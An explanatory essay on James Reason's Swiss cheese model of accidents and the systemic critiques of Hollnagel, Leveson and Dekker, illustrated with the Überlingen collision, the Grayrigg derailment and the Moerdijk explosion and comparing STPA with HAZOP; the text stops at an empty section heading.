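# The Swiss cheese model of accidents and its systemic critics: Hollnagel, Leveson and Dekker

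## What does the Swiss cheese model claim?

The Swiss cheese model describes how accidents happen in hazardous organisations such as airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, developed it between 1987 and 2000. It depicts an organisation's safeguards as slices of cheese standing one behind another, each with holes. A hazard that gets through one slice normally stops at the next. An accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and the hazard reaches people or property. Safety managers and accident investigators in many industries use the model, and it is one of the best-known ideas in safety research. Persistent critics think it is too simple for systems in which people, software and organisations interact.

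### Defences and the holes in them

The slices come from the nuclear engineering practice of defence in depth, which protects a system with several layers so that one failure is not enough to cause a loss. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) counts among the layers engineered devices (such as alarms and automatic shutdowns), people (pilots, surgeons, control room operators) and procedures. Using several layers is attractive partly because they should rarely all fail at once. If three layers fail independently, and each fails one time in a hundred, all three fail together one time in a million. But in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, a defence of the model, the sociologist Hopkins (2023) argues that major accidents happen because barriers that everyone thought were in place were missing, and seldom because independent layers failed together by chance.

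Reason attributed the holes to active failures and latent conditions. An active failure, or unsafe act, is an error or violation by front-line staff that has an immediate effect. At Chernobyl, the operators switched off one safety system after another. A latent condition is a weakness that lies dormant, sometimes for years, until it combines with other factors. Designers, managers and procedure writers create many of these conditions, though Reason adds that their decisions need not have been mistakes. A latent condition can provoke errors in the workplace, through understaffing or time pressure. It can also create a lasting hole in a defence, such as an alarm that nobody trusts.

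Active and latent failures usually occur together. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, the immediate cause was an oversight by the crew. But the crew was also overworked and understaffed, and managers were pressing it to keep a tight docking schedule at Dover. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, took this to be the general pattern. Several factors combine, and each is necessary, meaning the accident would not have happened without it, but none is sufficient to cause the accident on its own.

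In the same paper he compared latent conditions to "resident pathogens", germs that a body carries without harm until stress or some other trigger sets off a disease. He proposed that organisations look for their pathogens before anything goes wrong, because nobody can foresee all the local triggers or the endless, sometimes bizarre forms that unsafe acts take. The search should reach the top, since senior people have the most opportunity to create pathogens. Ten years later he gave the same advice by comparing unsafe acts to mosquitoes, which are better dealt with by draining the swamp than by swatting them one by one.

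Reason's numerical evidence was thin. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and found 387 root causes. It attributed 52% of them to human performance and 33% to design. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. That figure matches the share of all root causes classed as "failure to follow procedures" alone, which made up 16% of the human performance problems. Lack of knowledge or training accounted for another 18% of those problems and miscommunication for 6%, and operators presumably had some part in both. The data support the view that most causes arose away from the control desk, but the 8% figure probably makes the case look stronger than it was.

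### From five planes to a piece of cheese

Reason had the idea of pathogens, but the drawing came from John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer he had met at a conference on human error in 1981. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model based partly on interviews with both men, the two sketched it on a paper napkin in a pub one evening in 1987. Reason was struggling with a book and felt that to explain what goes wrong he first had to say what ought to go right. Wreathall drew overlapping planes to stand for a working organisation, and Reason put holes in them.

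The 1990 version has five planes. The first is the decision makers at the top, who set goals and allocate money, people and time. The second is line managers, who carry out the strategy in departments such as training and maintenance. The third is the preconditions for good work, such as reliable equipment and a skilled, alert workforce. The fourth is productive activities, and the fifth is defences. Each plane has its characteristic failure. A poor decision at the top may lead to a deficient training department, which may leave staff ignorant of the system or under undue time pressure, and either condition can lead to many unsafe acts. Reason did not describe this as a fixed sequence, since a management deficiency can produce many bad preconditions, each of which can also have many other causes in management. He also drew four feedback loops running back to management. Most organisations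 had the first, accident reporting, but few had the two that would have provided information about latent conditions.

In these drawings, management decisions could still affect the defences only through an unsafe act. In 1993, after studying more accident reports, Reason added a path directly from management decisions to the defences, so the model now allowed for accidents without any front-line error. Hopkins gives the losses of the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* as examples, since no unsafe act by either crew contributed and the causes lay in management decisions before launch. During the 1990s, on Wreathall's advice, Reason also replaced the term "latent failures" with "latent conditions", because a reasonable decision can create a weakness. A 1995 version of the diagram ran from top to bottom and had double-headed arrows for feedback. Reason soon dropped it, and Larouzee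 and Le Coze found no later work that used it.

The 1997 version, in the book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, reduces an accident to hazards, defences and losses. Reason dropped the five planes, having found it hard to say which parts of an organisation produce and which protect, since a pilot or a train driver does both. A triangle beneath the slices traces causes from unsafe acts down through the local workplace to the organisation, and the path that bypasses unsafe acts remains. The book also has a plainer drawing, without the triangle, in which some holes are due to active failures and others to latent conditions. Hopkins considers it less helpful because it doesn't show where the holes come from.

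The plain drawing is the one that spread. Reason published it in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000 for doctors, who knew less about human factors than people in aviation did. It shows slices of cheese with an arrow through the holes. The name probably came from Rob Lee, who suggested the likeness in the early 1990s, when he was head of Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, after seeing the round holes in one of the 1990 drawings. Reason's article still explains active failures and latent conditions, but the drawing marks neither and leaves out the earlier triangle of causes. The text also describes holes that are "continually opening, shutting, and shifting their location", which a still picture cannot show. Reason did once draw a mouse nibbling at one of the layers, according to *pure reason*, an article about him in the magazine Safeguard, but the cheese remained a static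 metaphor.

Much of the later argument depends on which of these drawings a critic has in mind. Larouzee and Le Coze found that critics address only the 2000 drawing.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided above Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Reason used the accident as a worked example in an annex to *Revisiting the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents*, a 2006 note he wrote with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation.

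A single controller in Zurich was working two positions that night while his colleague rested. Engineers were doing maintenance on the control centre's systems. The controller noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later the collision avoidance systems on board, known as TCAS, told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, and both aircraft went down together. The annex sorts the factors under three heads, and the main findings of the German investigation fit under them like this:

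| Head | Factors at Überlingen |
|---|---|
| Active failures | The controller saw the conflict too late; the Tupolev's crew went on descending after TCAS told them to climb |
| Latent conditions | Managers had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night; rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory on how crews should treat TCAS advice |
| Breached defences | The controller's separation of the aircraft; the visual conflict alert on his screen, which was unavailable during the maintenance; the telephone, on which controllers in Karlsruhe tried and failed to warn Zurich; TCAS |

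An investigator who stopped at the first row would have blamed a controller and a flight crew. The second row explains why a competent person was alone at two screens, and why a trained crew might think the controller's instruction took priority over the one from TCAS. Most of the entries also pass the test for a necessary cause. If the second controller had been at his desk, or if both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would very probably have missed each other.

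Some of the factors fit the model less neatly. The maintenance work weakened both the alert and the telephones that night, so those two slices did not fail independently. TCAS also does not fit well as a hole, because it gave compatible advice to both cockpits and the problem was the conflict between that advice and the controller's instruction.

### What the picture is good for

The Eurocontrol note considers three uses of the model: communication, the analysis of accidents and the measurement of safety. In a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, it concedes that the model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods", and adds that Reason never meant it as a scientific model of that kind. Since no crucial experiment could lead anyone to reject the model, it has to be judged by its usefulness, and it is more useful for some of these purposes than for others.

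One would expect the Swiss cheese model to do best at communication. Thomas Perneger, a physician and researcher in Geneva, tested this with a questionnaire, handed out at a conference on health care quality and posted online. It showed the 2000 picture with its labels hidden and asked what the parts meant. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005), he analysed the answers of the 85 people, from 31 countries, who called themselves very or quite familiar with the model. Nearly nine in ten of them thought it very or quite useful.

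The respondents did not agree on what the model showed. While 71.8% took a slice to be a barrier that protects patients, only 48.2% read the arrow as the path from hazard to harm. When asked where an active error appears, 30.6% correctly chose one of the holes. Almost everyone (89.4%) would make the system safer by plugging a hole, but just 31.8% would add a slice, which is the most direct application of defence in depth. On average, the respondents gave 15.3 "correct" answers out of 23. This score overstates their understanding, because leaving a wrong statement unticked counted as correct, and someone who ticked nothing would have scored 12. On average, they ticked 5.3 of the 11 statements that fit the model.

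The respondents were volunteers, nobody had validated the questionnaire, and the answer key was Perneger's own reading of Reason. Still, people who chose to take a quiz on the model probably knew it better than most of their colleagues. Larouzee and Le Coze consider the picture's looseness part of its strength, because people with different training can use it to talk to each other. That seems right for starting a conversation, but the looseness is a concern if a hospital then wants its staff to agree on what to fix.

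Accident analysis requires more of the model, which gives investigators little guidance on what counts as a slice or how one hole relates to another. Investigators can also look too far back. If they look for latent conditions they will nearly always find some, because every organisation has them, so finding them after an accident does little to confirm the model. Reason himself wrote in the 1997 book that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote in time and place from the accident. In 2004 Young and colleagues, in a paper that Larouzee and Le Coze cite, warned of a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders" in cases where ordinary human error might have been the main factor. The same year Reason gave a talk on whether Swiss cheese was past its sell-by date.

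Measurement is the hardest of the three. In 1990 Reason had hoped to find general signs of an organisation's health, comparable to blood pressure or a white cell count. He admitted that the pathogen idea was "far from being a workable theory", and that it would fail if people could identify latent conditions only after an accident. Work for the oil company Shell did produce a list of general failure types to serve as indicators, in a method called Tripod. The Swiss cheese model includes no such indicators and no scale, and holes that keep opening and shutting would be difficult to count. Reason continued to defend the model, writing in 2008 that he still thought of it as systemic, and that in his business practical utility mattered more than a truth that is mostly unknowable.

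Three critics want more than that from a model of accidents. Hollnagel, who co-wrote the Eurocontrol note with Reason, classes the Swiss cheese model as "complex linear". He starts instead from performance variability, his term for the ordinary adjustments people make to get work done under changing conditions. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls the Swiss cheese model a relabelled version of H. W. Heinrich's old image of an accident as a row of falling dominoes. She proposes STAMP, a model that treats safety as a matter of enforcing constraints on how a system behaves. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, objects that the Swiss cheese model gives a static view of organisations, which in his account can drift into failure through small steps that each seem reasonable.

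## Does the model treat an accident as a chain of events?

Perhaps the most common complaint about the Swiss cheese model is that it treats an accident as a chain, in which each failure leads to the next. Hollnagel, Leveson and Dekker all make this complaint but mean different things by it. Leveson's version is the bluntest and depends on a much older picture of accidents.

### Dominoes, old and new

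In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), H. W. Heinrich compared an accident to a row of five dominoes. The first is a person's social environment and ancestry, the second a fault in that person, the third an unsafe act or a mechanical hazard, the fourth the accident and the fifth the injury. If the first falls, it brings down the rest. Heinrich wanted engineers to concentrate on the third domino, because removing it keeps the last two standing. Few people now defend a theory that starts from ancestry, so comparing the Swiss cheese model to Heinrich's dominoes is a criticism.

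Leveson wrote in 2011 that Reason had "reinvented the domino model", with slices of cheese in place of dominoes. In a paper from the same year, which Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she added that his model leaves out the underlying causes of events, except for a lack of barriers to stop the events from spreading. Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) still places the two models together, in a series of diagrams that starts with the chain of events behind a tank explosion.

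In his 2004 book *Barriers and Accident Prevention*, Hollnagel sorts accident models into three classes. Simple linear models, such as Heinrich's, explain an accident as a series of events in a fixed order, and the remedy is to remove one of the causes. Complex linear, or epidemiological, models explain it as a combination of latent conditions and unsafe acts, and the remedy is to strengthen the defences. Hollnagel puts Reason's model in this second class. In systemic models, the third class, causes and effects act on each other and the situation keeps changing. Hollnagel objects that every influence in Reason's model runs one way, towards the accident, which is a milder criticism than accusing Reason of copying Heinrich.

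Dekker makes the broadest criticism. In *Safety Differently* (2015), he treats the model as a leading example of "Cartesian-Newtonian" thinking about safety, in terms of linear causes and closed systems. Safeguard's article on Reason uses similar language and connects the model to a view of organisations as machines made of components, layers and linkages.

Leveson is also credited with a harsher sentence, that Reason's model is "no longer adapted" to today's accidents. The Eurocontrol note attributed it to a paper she published in 2004, *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, and Larouzee and Le Coze repeat the attribution. But the sentence is not in that paper. Leveson argues there that changes in technology and society are "stretching the limits of current accident models", and she never mentions Swiss cheese. Reason's name appears only in the references, as co-editor of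 a book.

### Sufficient and necessary causes

Hopkins answers the charge that Reason's model treats accidents like falling dominoes by distinguishing sufficient causes from necessary ones. A sufficient cause brings about its effect as long as nothing else changes. Each falling domino is a sufficient cause of the next one's fall, so anyone who sees the first one tip can predict that the last will fall. In Reason's model, a breach of the first barrier does not make the second fail, and the second should normally hold. Each breach is therefore a necessary cause of the accident but not a sufficient one. If any one barrier had held, the accident would not have happened, which is why well-defended systems have so few major accidents.

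Hopkins admits that necessary causes are easy to find. For example, an injured worker would not have been hurt if they had stayed at home that day. Investigators have to pick out the necessary causes that somebody can control, and Hopkins values the model because it directs them to these.

The contrast is clearer for real dominoes than for Heinrich's theory. Hopkins quotes a passage in which Heinrich concedes that the row often stays up, since a person with faults may not act unsafely and an unsafe act may not lead to an accident. Heinrich's factors were therefore not sufficient causes either, and his advice to take out the third domino works as long as that domino is necessary. On this point he was closer to Reason than the picture of falling dominoes suggests. But in Heinrich's row each factor arises from the one before it, whereas two of Reason's barriers can fail for unrelated reasons.

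Leveson's comparison fits Reason's 1990 version best, because its path from poor decisions at the top to unsafe acts somewhat resembles a row of dominoes, even though the sequence was not fixed. Hopkins tests her claim against Reason's 1997 book, where the resemblance is much weaker.

Leveson has a better argument that doesn't depend on the dominoes. Her 2004 paper discusses the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India. Someone had left out a safety disk when workers washed some pipes, and by her account that omission was a necessary cause of the accident. But the company had also shut off refrigeration, put off maintenance and cut the workforce, and she argues that if the disk had been in place, something else would have triggered an accident. An investigator can thus find a necessary cause, remove it, and leave the plant almost as dangerous as before. Reason would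 have agreed, since this was why he wanted to fix underlying conditions (draining swamps) instead of individual errors (swatting mosquitoes). The argument counts against investigators who stop at the first barrier they know how to repair.

Another difficulty with necessary causes is that many latent conditions seem to be causes in a different, statistical sense. Hopkins describes this third sense of "cause" in a footnote, using the example "smoking causes lung cancer", which is true even though some smokers never get the disease and some non-smokers do. Similarly, time pressure makes errors more likely, but an investigator can rarely show that a particular error would not have happened without it. At Bhopal, the missing disk fits the definition of a necessary cause much more easily than the budget cuts do.

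### Leveson's other claims

Hopkins finds four more claims about Reason in Leveson's 2011 book, *Engineering a Safer World*, and rejects them all. Leveson says the model assumes a single root cause, but the 1997 version allows for several organisational weaknesses contributing to the same accident. She says it emphasises human error, but Reason traces errors back to the workplace and the organisation, and includes a path to an accident that involves no front-line error. She also says the model discounts systemic factors and overlooks causes that go back years. The last claim is plainly untrue, because Reason's latent conditions can exist for years before an accident.

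Leveson probably didn't aim all four criticisms at Reason, though. According to Hopkins's page references, the claims about root causes and human error appear on the same page as the sentence about dominoes, so readers will naturally apply them to the Swiss cheese model. Her complaint about early origins and her criticism that event chains discount systemic factors both come from a discussion of event chains in general, with Bhopal as the example. Her remark there that "the foundation for an accident is often laid years before" was already in the 2004 paper, which doesn't discuss Reason's model. Leveson's mistake was to class the Swiss cheese model with event chains, and so to attribute to it faults that she had found in other models.

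Larouzee and Le Coze also object to Leveson's statement that the final event in the model is an operator's unsafe act, because the final event is the accident. This is a quibble if she meant the last cause before the accident. A better reply is that the model has not required an unsafe act since 1993. Leveson herself accuses Hollnagel of attacking straw men in *Safety III*, and Hopkins quotes that accusation against her.

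### Newton and Descartes

Dekker traces the belief that every effect must have an equal cause to Newton's third law, which states that for every action there is an equal and opposite reaction. He objects that disasters can grow out of small, banal things that normal people do at work. Hopkins replies that the law has nothing to do with how serious the consequences are, so it is consistent with a tiny cause having an enormous effect. When a finger pulls a trigger, the trigger pushes back on the finger with equal force, but the law implies no equivalence between that force and the death of whoever the bullet hits.

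Hopkins is right about the physics. Without appealing to Newton, Dekker could still warn people against looking for a big cause behind every big disaster, and that would be good advice. But it would not be a criticism of Reason's model, in which accidents come from combinations of ordinary weaknesses.

Newton's physics is also deterministic, so someone who knew a system's present state completely could work out its future. Nobody knows a workplace that well, so nobody can list causes sufficient to determine what happens next. Dekker infers that tracing an accident back to its causes is of doubtful value too. Hopkins accepts all of this except the inference. An investigator's job is to find conditions without which the accident would not have happened and to recommend changes that make similar accidents less likely, and neither task requires predicting the future.

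That reply seems right, but it still requires a weak prediction, because a recommendation is worth making only if the same condition is likely to matter again. Dekker's separate worry about hindsight concerns how investigators judge the people involved.

Dekker thinks Descartes' division between mind and matter lies behind the habit of attributing an accident to either mechanical failure or human error, and treating "human error" as the end of the explanation. Some investigators do this. But in Hopkins's example of an operator who misreads a badly lit dial, the Swiss cheese model would count the lighting as a cause of the error.

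### Do the layers fail independently?

Leveson and Dekker also object that the model assumes its layers are independent. This objection matters more in practice than the argument about Newton because it affects how safe people think a system is.

The one-in-a-million figure for three layers that each fail one time in a hundred holds only if nothing can disable them together. Suppose that a common cause, such as a power cut, disables all three one time in a thousand. The total becomes:

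0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001001

This is about one in a thousand, roughly a thousand times the risk with independent layers, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause. Adding layers barely helps if the power cut disables them too. A fourth layer that fails one time in a hundred would reduce the chance of a coincidental failure to one in a hundred million, but the total would stay at about one in a thousand. With three layers, coincidence would be the larger part of the risk only if the common cause were rarer than one in a million.

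Hopkins concedes in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent, but says that this "is not the fault of the model". He also accepts that barriers sometimes depend on each other so completely that the collapse of one brings down the rest, which is how dominoes behave. Dekker remarked in 2002 that the layers interact. Reason's 1997 drawing is consistent with both points, because the organisation sits beneath all the slices and one management decision could open holes in several of them.

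Multiplying the layers' failure rates without asking what the layers have in common is a misuse of the model. The plain drawing of 2000 makes this mistake easy because it shows the slices as unconnected and leaves out the triangle of organisational causes, which would have suggested a common source.

### Two meanings of "systemic"

Larouzee and Le Coze complain that critics look only at the 2000 drawing, and they also dispute Hollnagel's classification of the model. They consider it systemic because it covers the whole organisation, including senior managers, whereas older approaches stopped at front-line staff. They suggest it may even be more systemic than some of its rivals because it shows the influence of senior people more clearly. Hopkins responds to Leveson in a similar way, saying that organisational factors are systemic factors.

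Hollnagel made a different criticism, based on his definition of a systemic model as one whose causes and effects act on each other. A model can include everyone from the boardroom to the cockpit and still fail to meet this definition if all its influences run towards the accident. The feedback loops in Reason's 1990 drawing showed how managers could learn about problems, not how an accident develops. Reason's 1995 version had two-way arrows, but he soon dropped it. "Complex linear" therefore seems a fair label for the versions that people use. Larouzee and Le Coze are more convincing when they deny that a more complex model is automatically more relevant. They also suspect that the criticism has commercial as well as scientific motives, and apply the point to Reason too, who worked part-time for Wreathall's consulting company until 2012.

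Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, quote a more favourable description of the model from a Eurocontrol note that Hollnagel himself co-wrote. The note describes an accident as an "unlikely and often unforeseeable conjunction of several contributing factors" from different levels of the system. According to their summary of the note, the picture was never meant to suggest that the order of events in it is an order of causes.

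### Three methods at Grayrigg

Underwood and Waterson then analysed one railway accident with three methods to test whether a method based on the Swiss cheese model would give a narrower account than methods designed to be systemic.

On 23 February 2007, an express train derailed at a set of points near Grayrigg, in north-west England. One passenger died and 30 people were seriously injured. Steel stretcher bars hold the two movable rails in a set of points the right distance apart. A joint on one bar failed, and the gap between a movable rail and the fixed rail beside it was too wide, so the wheels of passing trains began to strike the movable rail. The repeated blows broke the other bars. Up to this point, the accident resembles a row of falling dominoes.

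The human part of the accident doesn't form a chain of events. A local track manager had volunteered to inspect the points on 18 February, but forgot. A review meeting the next day missed the omission, and staff recorded the inspection as complete. These mistakes didn't break the bars, but an inspection should have found the damage. The manager had combined two inspections into one, partly because of a staff shortage and a 2005 policy change that restricted access to the track. The mistakes also reflected the maintenance management of Network Rail, the company that runs Britain's railway infrastructure, which did not fully understand what its points needed.

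The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) had adapted the Swiss cheese method from Reason's model and used it in its investigations since 2002. The second method, AcciMap, comes from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. It charts decisions and events on six levels, from government down to the equipment at the scene. The third was Leveson's STAMP.

| Method | What the analysis showed | What it missed or lacked |
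|---|---|---|
| ATSB (Swiss cheese) | A few important individual actions, many poor local conditions and weak risk controls, and Network Rail's approach to maintenance behind many of them | The structure and boundary of the system; the effect of missing feedback on managers' decisions; the context of decisions higher up |
| AcciMap | Much the same pattern, with more of the context of management decisions | The structure and boundary of the system; the effect of missing feedback; the role of government, on which the source had no information |
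| STAMP | Who was responsible for controlling what, and with what information: for example, maintenance teams had no training in the correct gap, and the signalling system could not detect the failed points | A simple picture of the whole accident; whether changes at Network Rail since 2002 had raised the risk |

STAMP took about twice as long as either of the other two methods. Underwood and Waterson conclude that all three methods examine the system as a whole, and that investigators can still use the Swiss cheese model for this if they apply it through a properly developed method. They think the ATSB's version suits working investigators, who are short of time and have to explain their findings to others, while STAMP may suit researchers better.

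The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a Swiss cheese analysis must end in a single chain or a single culprit. It also gives Hollnagel some support, because we would expect a linear model to overlook missing feedback. But the AcciMap chart left it out too, and researchers generally count AcciMap as a systemic method.

The comparison is an imperfect test of Reason's own model. The Bureau had altered the model considerably and based its charts on AcciMap, so some of the similarity between the ATSB and AcciMap analyses was built in. Underwood did both the ATSB and STAMP analyses, Waterson did the AcciMap, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They also judged the methods partly by how well each covered the concepts of systems theory, on which Leveson had built STAMP. All three analyses drew on the same official accident report, so none could include evidence that the railway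 investigators had not already published.

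## Can an accident happen when every safeguard works as designed?

At Grayrigg a joint failed, steel bars broke and a manager forgot an inspection. Leveson's main argument against the older accident models is instead about accidents in which the parts work as designed and people still get hurt. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) concludes from such accidents that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

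### Safety and reliability

A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, while safety is a property of the whole system. Reliability is not necessary for safety. For example, a railway signal that often sticks at red is unreliable, but the trains it delays are in no danger of colliding. Reliability is not sufficient either, because the specification may be wrong.

Software is the clearest case, because a program doesn't wear out and may do exactly what its developers intended in a situation where that is dangerous. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson attributes most software-related losses to flawed requirements. Either the developers made wrong assumptions about how the system should operate, or they left some state of the system unhandled. A second copy of the program doesn't help, because it has the same flaw. Extra layers can also add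 problems. In her 2004 paper, Leveson describes a NASA experimental aircraft that had two versions of its control software. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the part that managed the redundancy, which engineers had added to protect against software errors.

In a component interaction accident, parts that each work as specified combine to produce a loss. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most probably because its software mistook a signal from the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was well above the ground. As Leveson points out, the components met their specified requirements, and the error was in the overall system design.

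Reliability still matters, because a jammed relief valve can kill people. Leveson accepts that component failures continue to cause accidents, but she objects that engineers treat preventing failures as their whole job.

### STAMP

Leveson's alternative, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. It starts from safety constraints, which are limits on how the system may behave, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. A loss occurs when interactions between parts of the system violate a constraint.

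Controllers, which can be programs, operators, managers or regulators, enforce the constraints. STAMP arranges them in a hierarchy in which each level constrains the one below. Controllers send down control actions such as valve commands, work instructions or regulations, and receive feedback from below through sensor readings, incident reports and audits.

Each controller also has a process model, which represents the state of whatever it controls. For an operator this is a mental model, and for a program it is a set of stored variables. The model can be wrong from the start, through poor training or a programming mistake, or become wrong when feedback is missing, late or incorrect. The controller may then do something that would be sensible if the model were correct. At Überlingen, the air traffic controller's process model did not include the advice TCAS was giving in the two cockpits.

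STAMP is systemic in Hollnagel's sense because its control actions and feedback form loops. Leveson also defines risk differently, by how well the controls can enforce the constraints rather than by the probability and severity of failures. Analysts therefore don't have to guess how often a program will misbehave or assume that layers fail independently. But a manager with a fixed budget still has to decide which danger to deal with first, and a probability would help more with that than this definition does.

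### The four steps of STPA

STAMP is a theory of accidents, and STPA is the method for applying it before an accident happens. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), which Leveson wrote with her MIT colleague John Thomas, sets out four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. Draw the control structure, with its controllers, control actions and feedback.
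3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
4. Work out scenarios that could lead to them.

In the third step, the analyst considers four ways each control action could be unsafe. The controller may fail to provide the action when it is needed, or provide it when it is dangerous. It may also provide the action too early, too late or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) gives the example of a car's computer that commands a shift into park while the car is moving. A failed sensor could lead to this command, but so could a correctly working program with a bad rule in it.

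### The explosion at Moerdijk

Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion of a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Shell had briefly stopped the unit to replace the catalyst pellets. During the restart, operators warmed the reactor with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed would not react with the catalyst. Scientists had once shown this in tests, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated them.

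The ethylbenzene did react, gas formed, and the pressure rose. Meanwhile, the liquid in a separation vessel passed its maximum level. An automatic protection system then closed the route to the flare, the tower where a plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The operators continued heating, which produced more gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices to control. The reactor burst, and the blast and burning pellets hit two people working opposite the unit.

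Leveson stresses that until the vessels gave way, the protection devices "worked as designed". That seems true of the equipment, but other safeguards failed. Shell generally did not follow its own procedures for managing change, which should have caught the new catalyst. The operators assigned to the restart lacked the qualifications that the site's safety report required. Operators had written the work instructions themselves, and no safety engineer had reviewed them. Moerdijk is therefore a good example of physical defences that met their specifications and together helped to cause an explosion, but not of an accident in which every safeguard worked.

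Leveson analysed the explosion with CAST, the STAMP-based method for past accidents. The STPA analysis below is only an illustration. It takes the events from her paper, but not the hazards, the table or the suggested remedy.

The losses are injuries and the destruction of the plant. The two relevant hazards are reactor pressure higher than the vessel can withstand and liquid entering the flare. The controller is the automatic protection system, its control action is "close the gas outlet", and its feedback is the liquid level in the separation vessel.

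| Way of being unsafe | "Close the gas outlet" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The outlet stays open when the liquid is above its maximum level | Liquid in the flare |
| Provided | The outlet closes while the reactor is producing gas quickly | Excess pressure |
| Wrong time or order | The outlet closes after liquid has already gone through | Liquid in the flare |
| Wrong duration | The outlet stays closed while the pressure keeps rising | Excess pressure |

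The designers had protected the flare. The two rows that end in excess pressure describe what happened in 2014, when the outlet closed while the reactor was full of gas and stayed closed because the control system had no automatic reset.

The fourth step is to explain how this could happen. A protection system that responds to the liquid level will close the outlet whatever the gas is doing. The designers thought a runaway reaction was impossible, so they had no reason to provide for one. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots where the reaction began. The operators had no training in starting up the plant. They expected alarms and swings in pressure, and had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was warming too slowly, so they added heat. One possible remedy is to stop the heating automatically whenever the outlet closes.

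All of this is much easier to see after the explosion. In 2013 an analyst would probably have shared the belief that ethylbenzene was harmless, and might have struck out the row about gas as impossible. The advantage of STPA is that the analyst still arrives at the row by considering when closing an outlet could be dangerous, without first having to think of the chemical reaction.

### A latent condition by another name?

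A defender of the Swiss cheese model could reply that it already accounts for the flaw at Moerdijk. The rule that closed the outlet was a latent condition, harmless until a restart with a changed catalyst. The untested catalyst and the unreviewed instructions were latent conditions too. Relief devices that are too small for the reaction are a hole, even if they meet their specification. Reason never required a part to be broken. Leveson's argument about reliability therefore counts much more against engineers who look only for failed components than against Reason.

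The reply is weaker on how the defences affected each other. At Moerdijk, the defence that kept liquid out of the flare disabled the one that released gas. An analyst could draw this as a hole in the gas release, but the drawing wouldn't show that another defence had made the hole. The analyst might also conclude that each slice should be more dependable, but a more dependable shut-off would still have trapped the gas. TCAS at Überlingen was hard to draw as a hole for a similar reason.

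STAMP explains conflicts between safeguards better than the idea of latent conditions does, because its diagram shows which controllers act on the same process and what information each one has. Otherwise, its advantage is smaller than Leveson suggests. Her central idea can be stretched to fit any accident as easily as Reason's can. If every loss involves a violated constraint, investigators can describe any accident as inadequate control, and no accident could show that STAMP is wrong. The Eurocontrol note conceded much the same about the Swiss cheese model.

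The better case for STAMP is that it helps the analyst decide where to look. Looking for latent conditions means searching a whole organisation with no obvious place to stop, whereas an analyst using STPA has a list of control actions and four things to check about each. Researchers can test whether this finds dangers that other methods miss.

### The fertiliser plant

The usual method in the chemical industry is HAZOP, the hazard and operability study. A team goes through a design and combines guide words with quantities to describe deviations, such as "no flow". Teaching slides from the University of Oklahoma list guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", and quantities such as flow, pressure and temperature. For each deviation, the team identifies causes and consequences and proposes actions.

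Jamal, Arif and colleagues (2022) compared HAZOP with STPA on a real system for removing carbon dioxide at a fertiliser plant. According to Leveson, who considers this the most scientific comparison so far, an experienced HAZOP team had reviewed the system before it went into operation and produced 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. A valve supplying seal gas should have closed when the methanator, a reactor that purifies hydrogen-rich gas, shut itself down. The HAZOP had not identified this requirement.

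Experienced STPA analysts who knew nothing about the fire then studied the same system, using only information available before the plant started up. They identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions that the plant had worked out only afterwards. Both the HAZOP and STPA teams found ordinary physical problems, such as a blocked valve. The STPA team also found unsafe or missing logic in the automation, missing feedback, and potentially conflicting commands from different controllers. The STPA team knew the plant less well than the HAZOP team and had less than half as many people and less than half as much time.

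This is a good result for STPA, and the blind design makes it more convincing than an analysis by people who already knew the answer. But HAZOP had missed the valve before the comparison began, so it could not do better than STPA on that flaw. A fair comparison would also need plants where HAZOP had caught the important problem, to see whether STPA caught it too. Leveson doesn't report how many recommendations the STPA team made, so it is unclear how much effort the plant would have spent on unimportant ones.

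The study was not independent of the method's developers either, since Thomas was one of its four authors. He also led the writing of a 2021 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The report found that the commission's staff could use STPA to discover real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, also produced its 2024 evaluation of STPA with him. Leveson herself says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

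The fertiliser study tested HAZOP, not the Swiss cheese model. It supports Leveson's claim that a search for deviations from a design can miss flaws in the design. Reason's model has no comparable procedure for reviewing a plant before it opens. Nobody tried to use it for that here, so the study can't show whether someone looking for latent conditions would have noticed the valve.

### Do analysts reach the same results?

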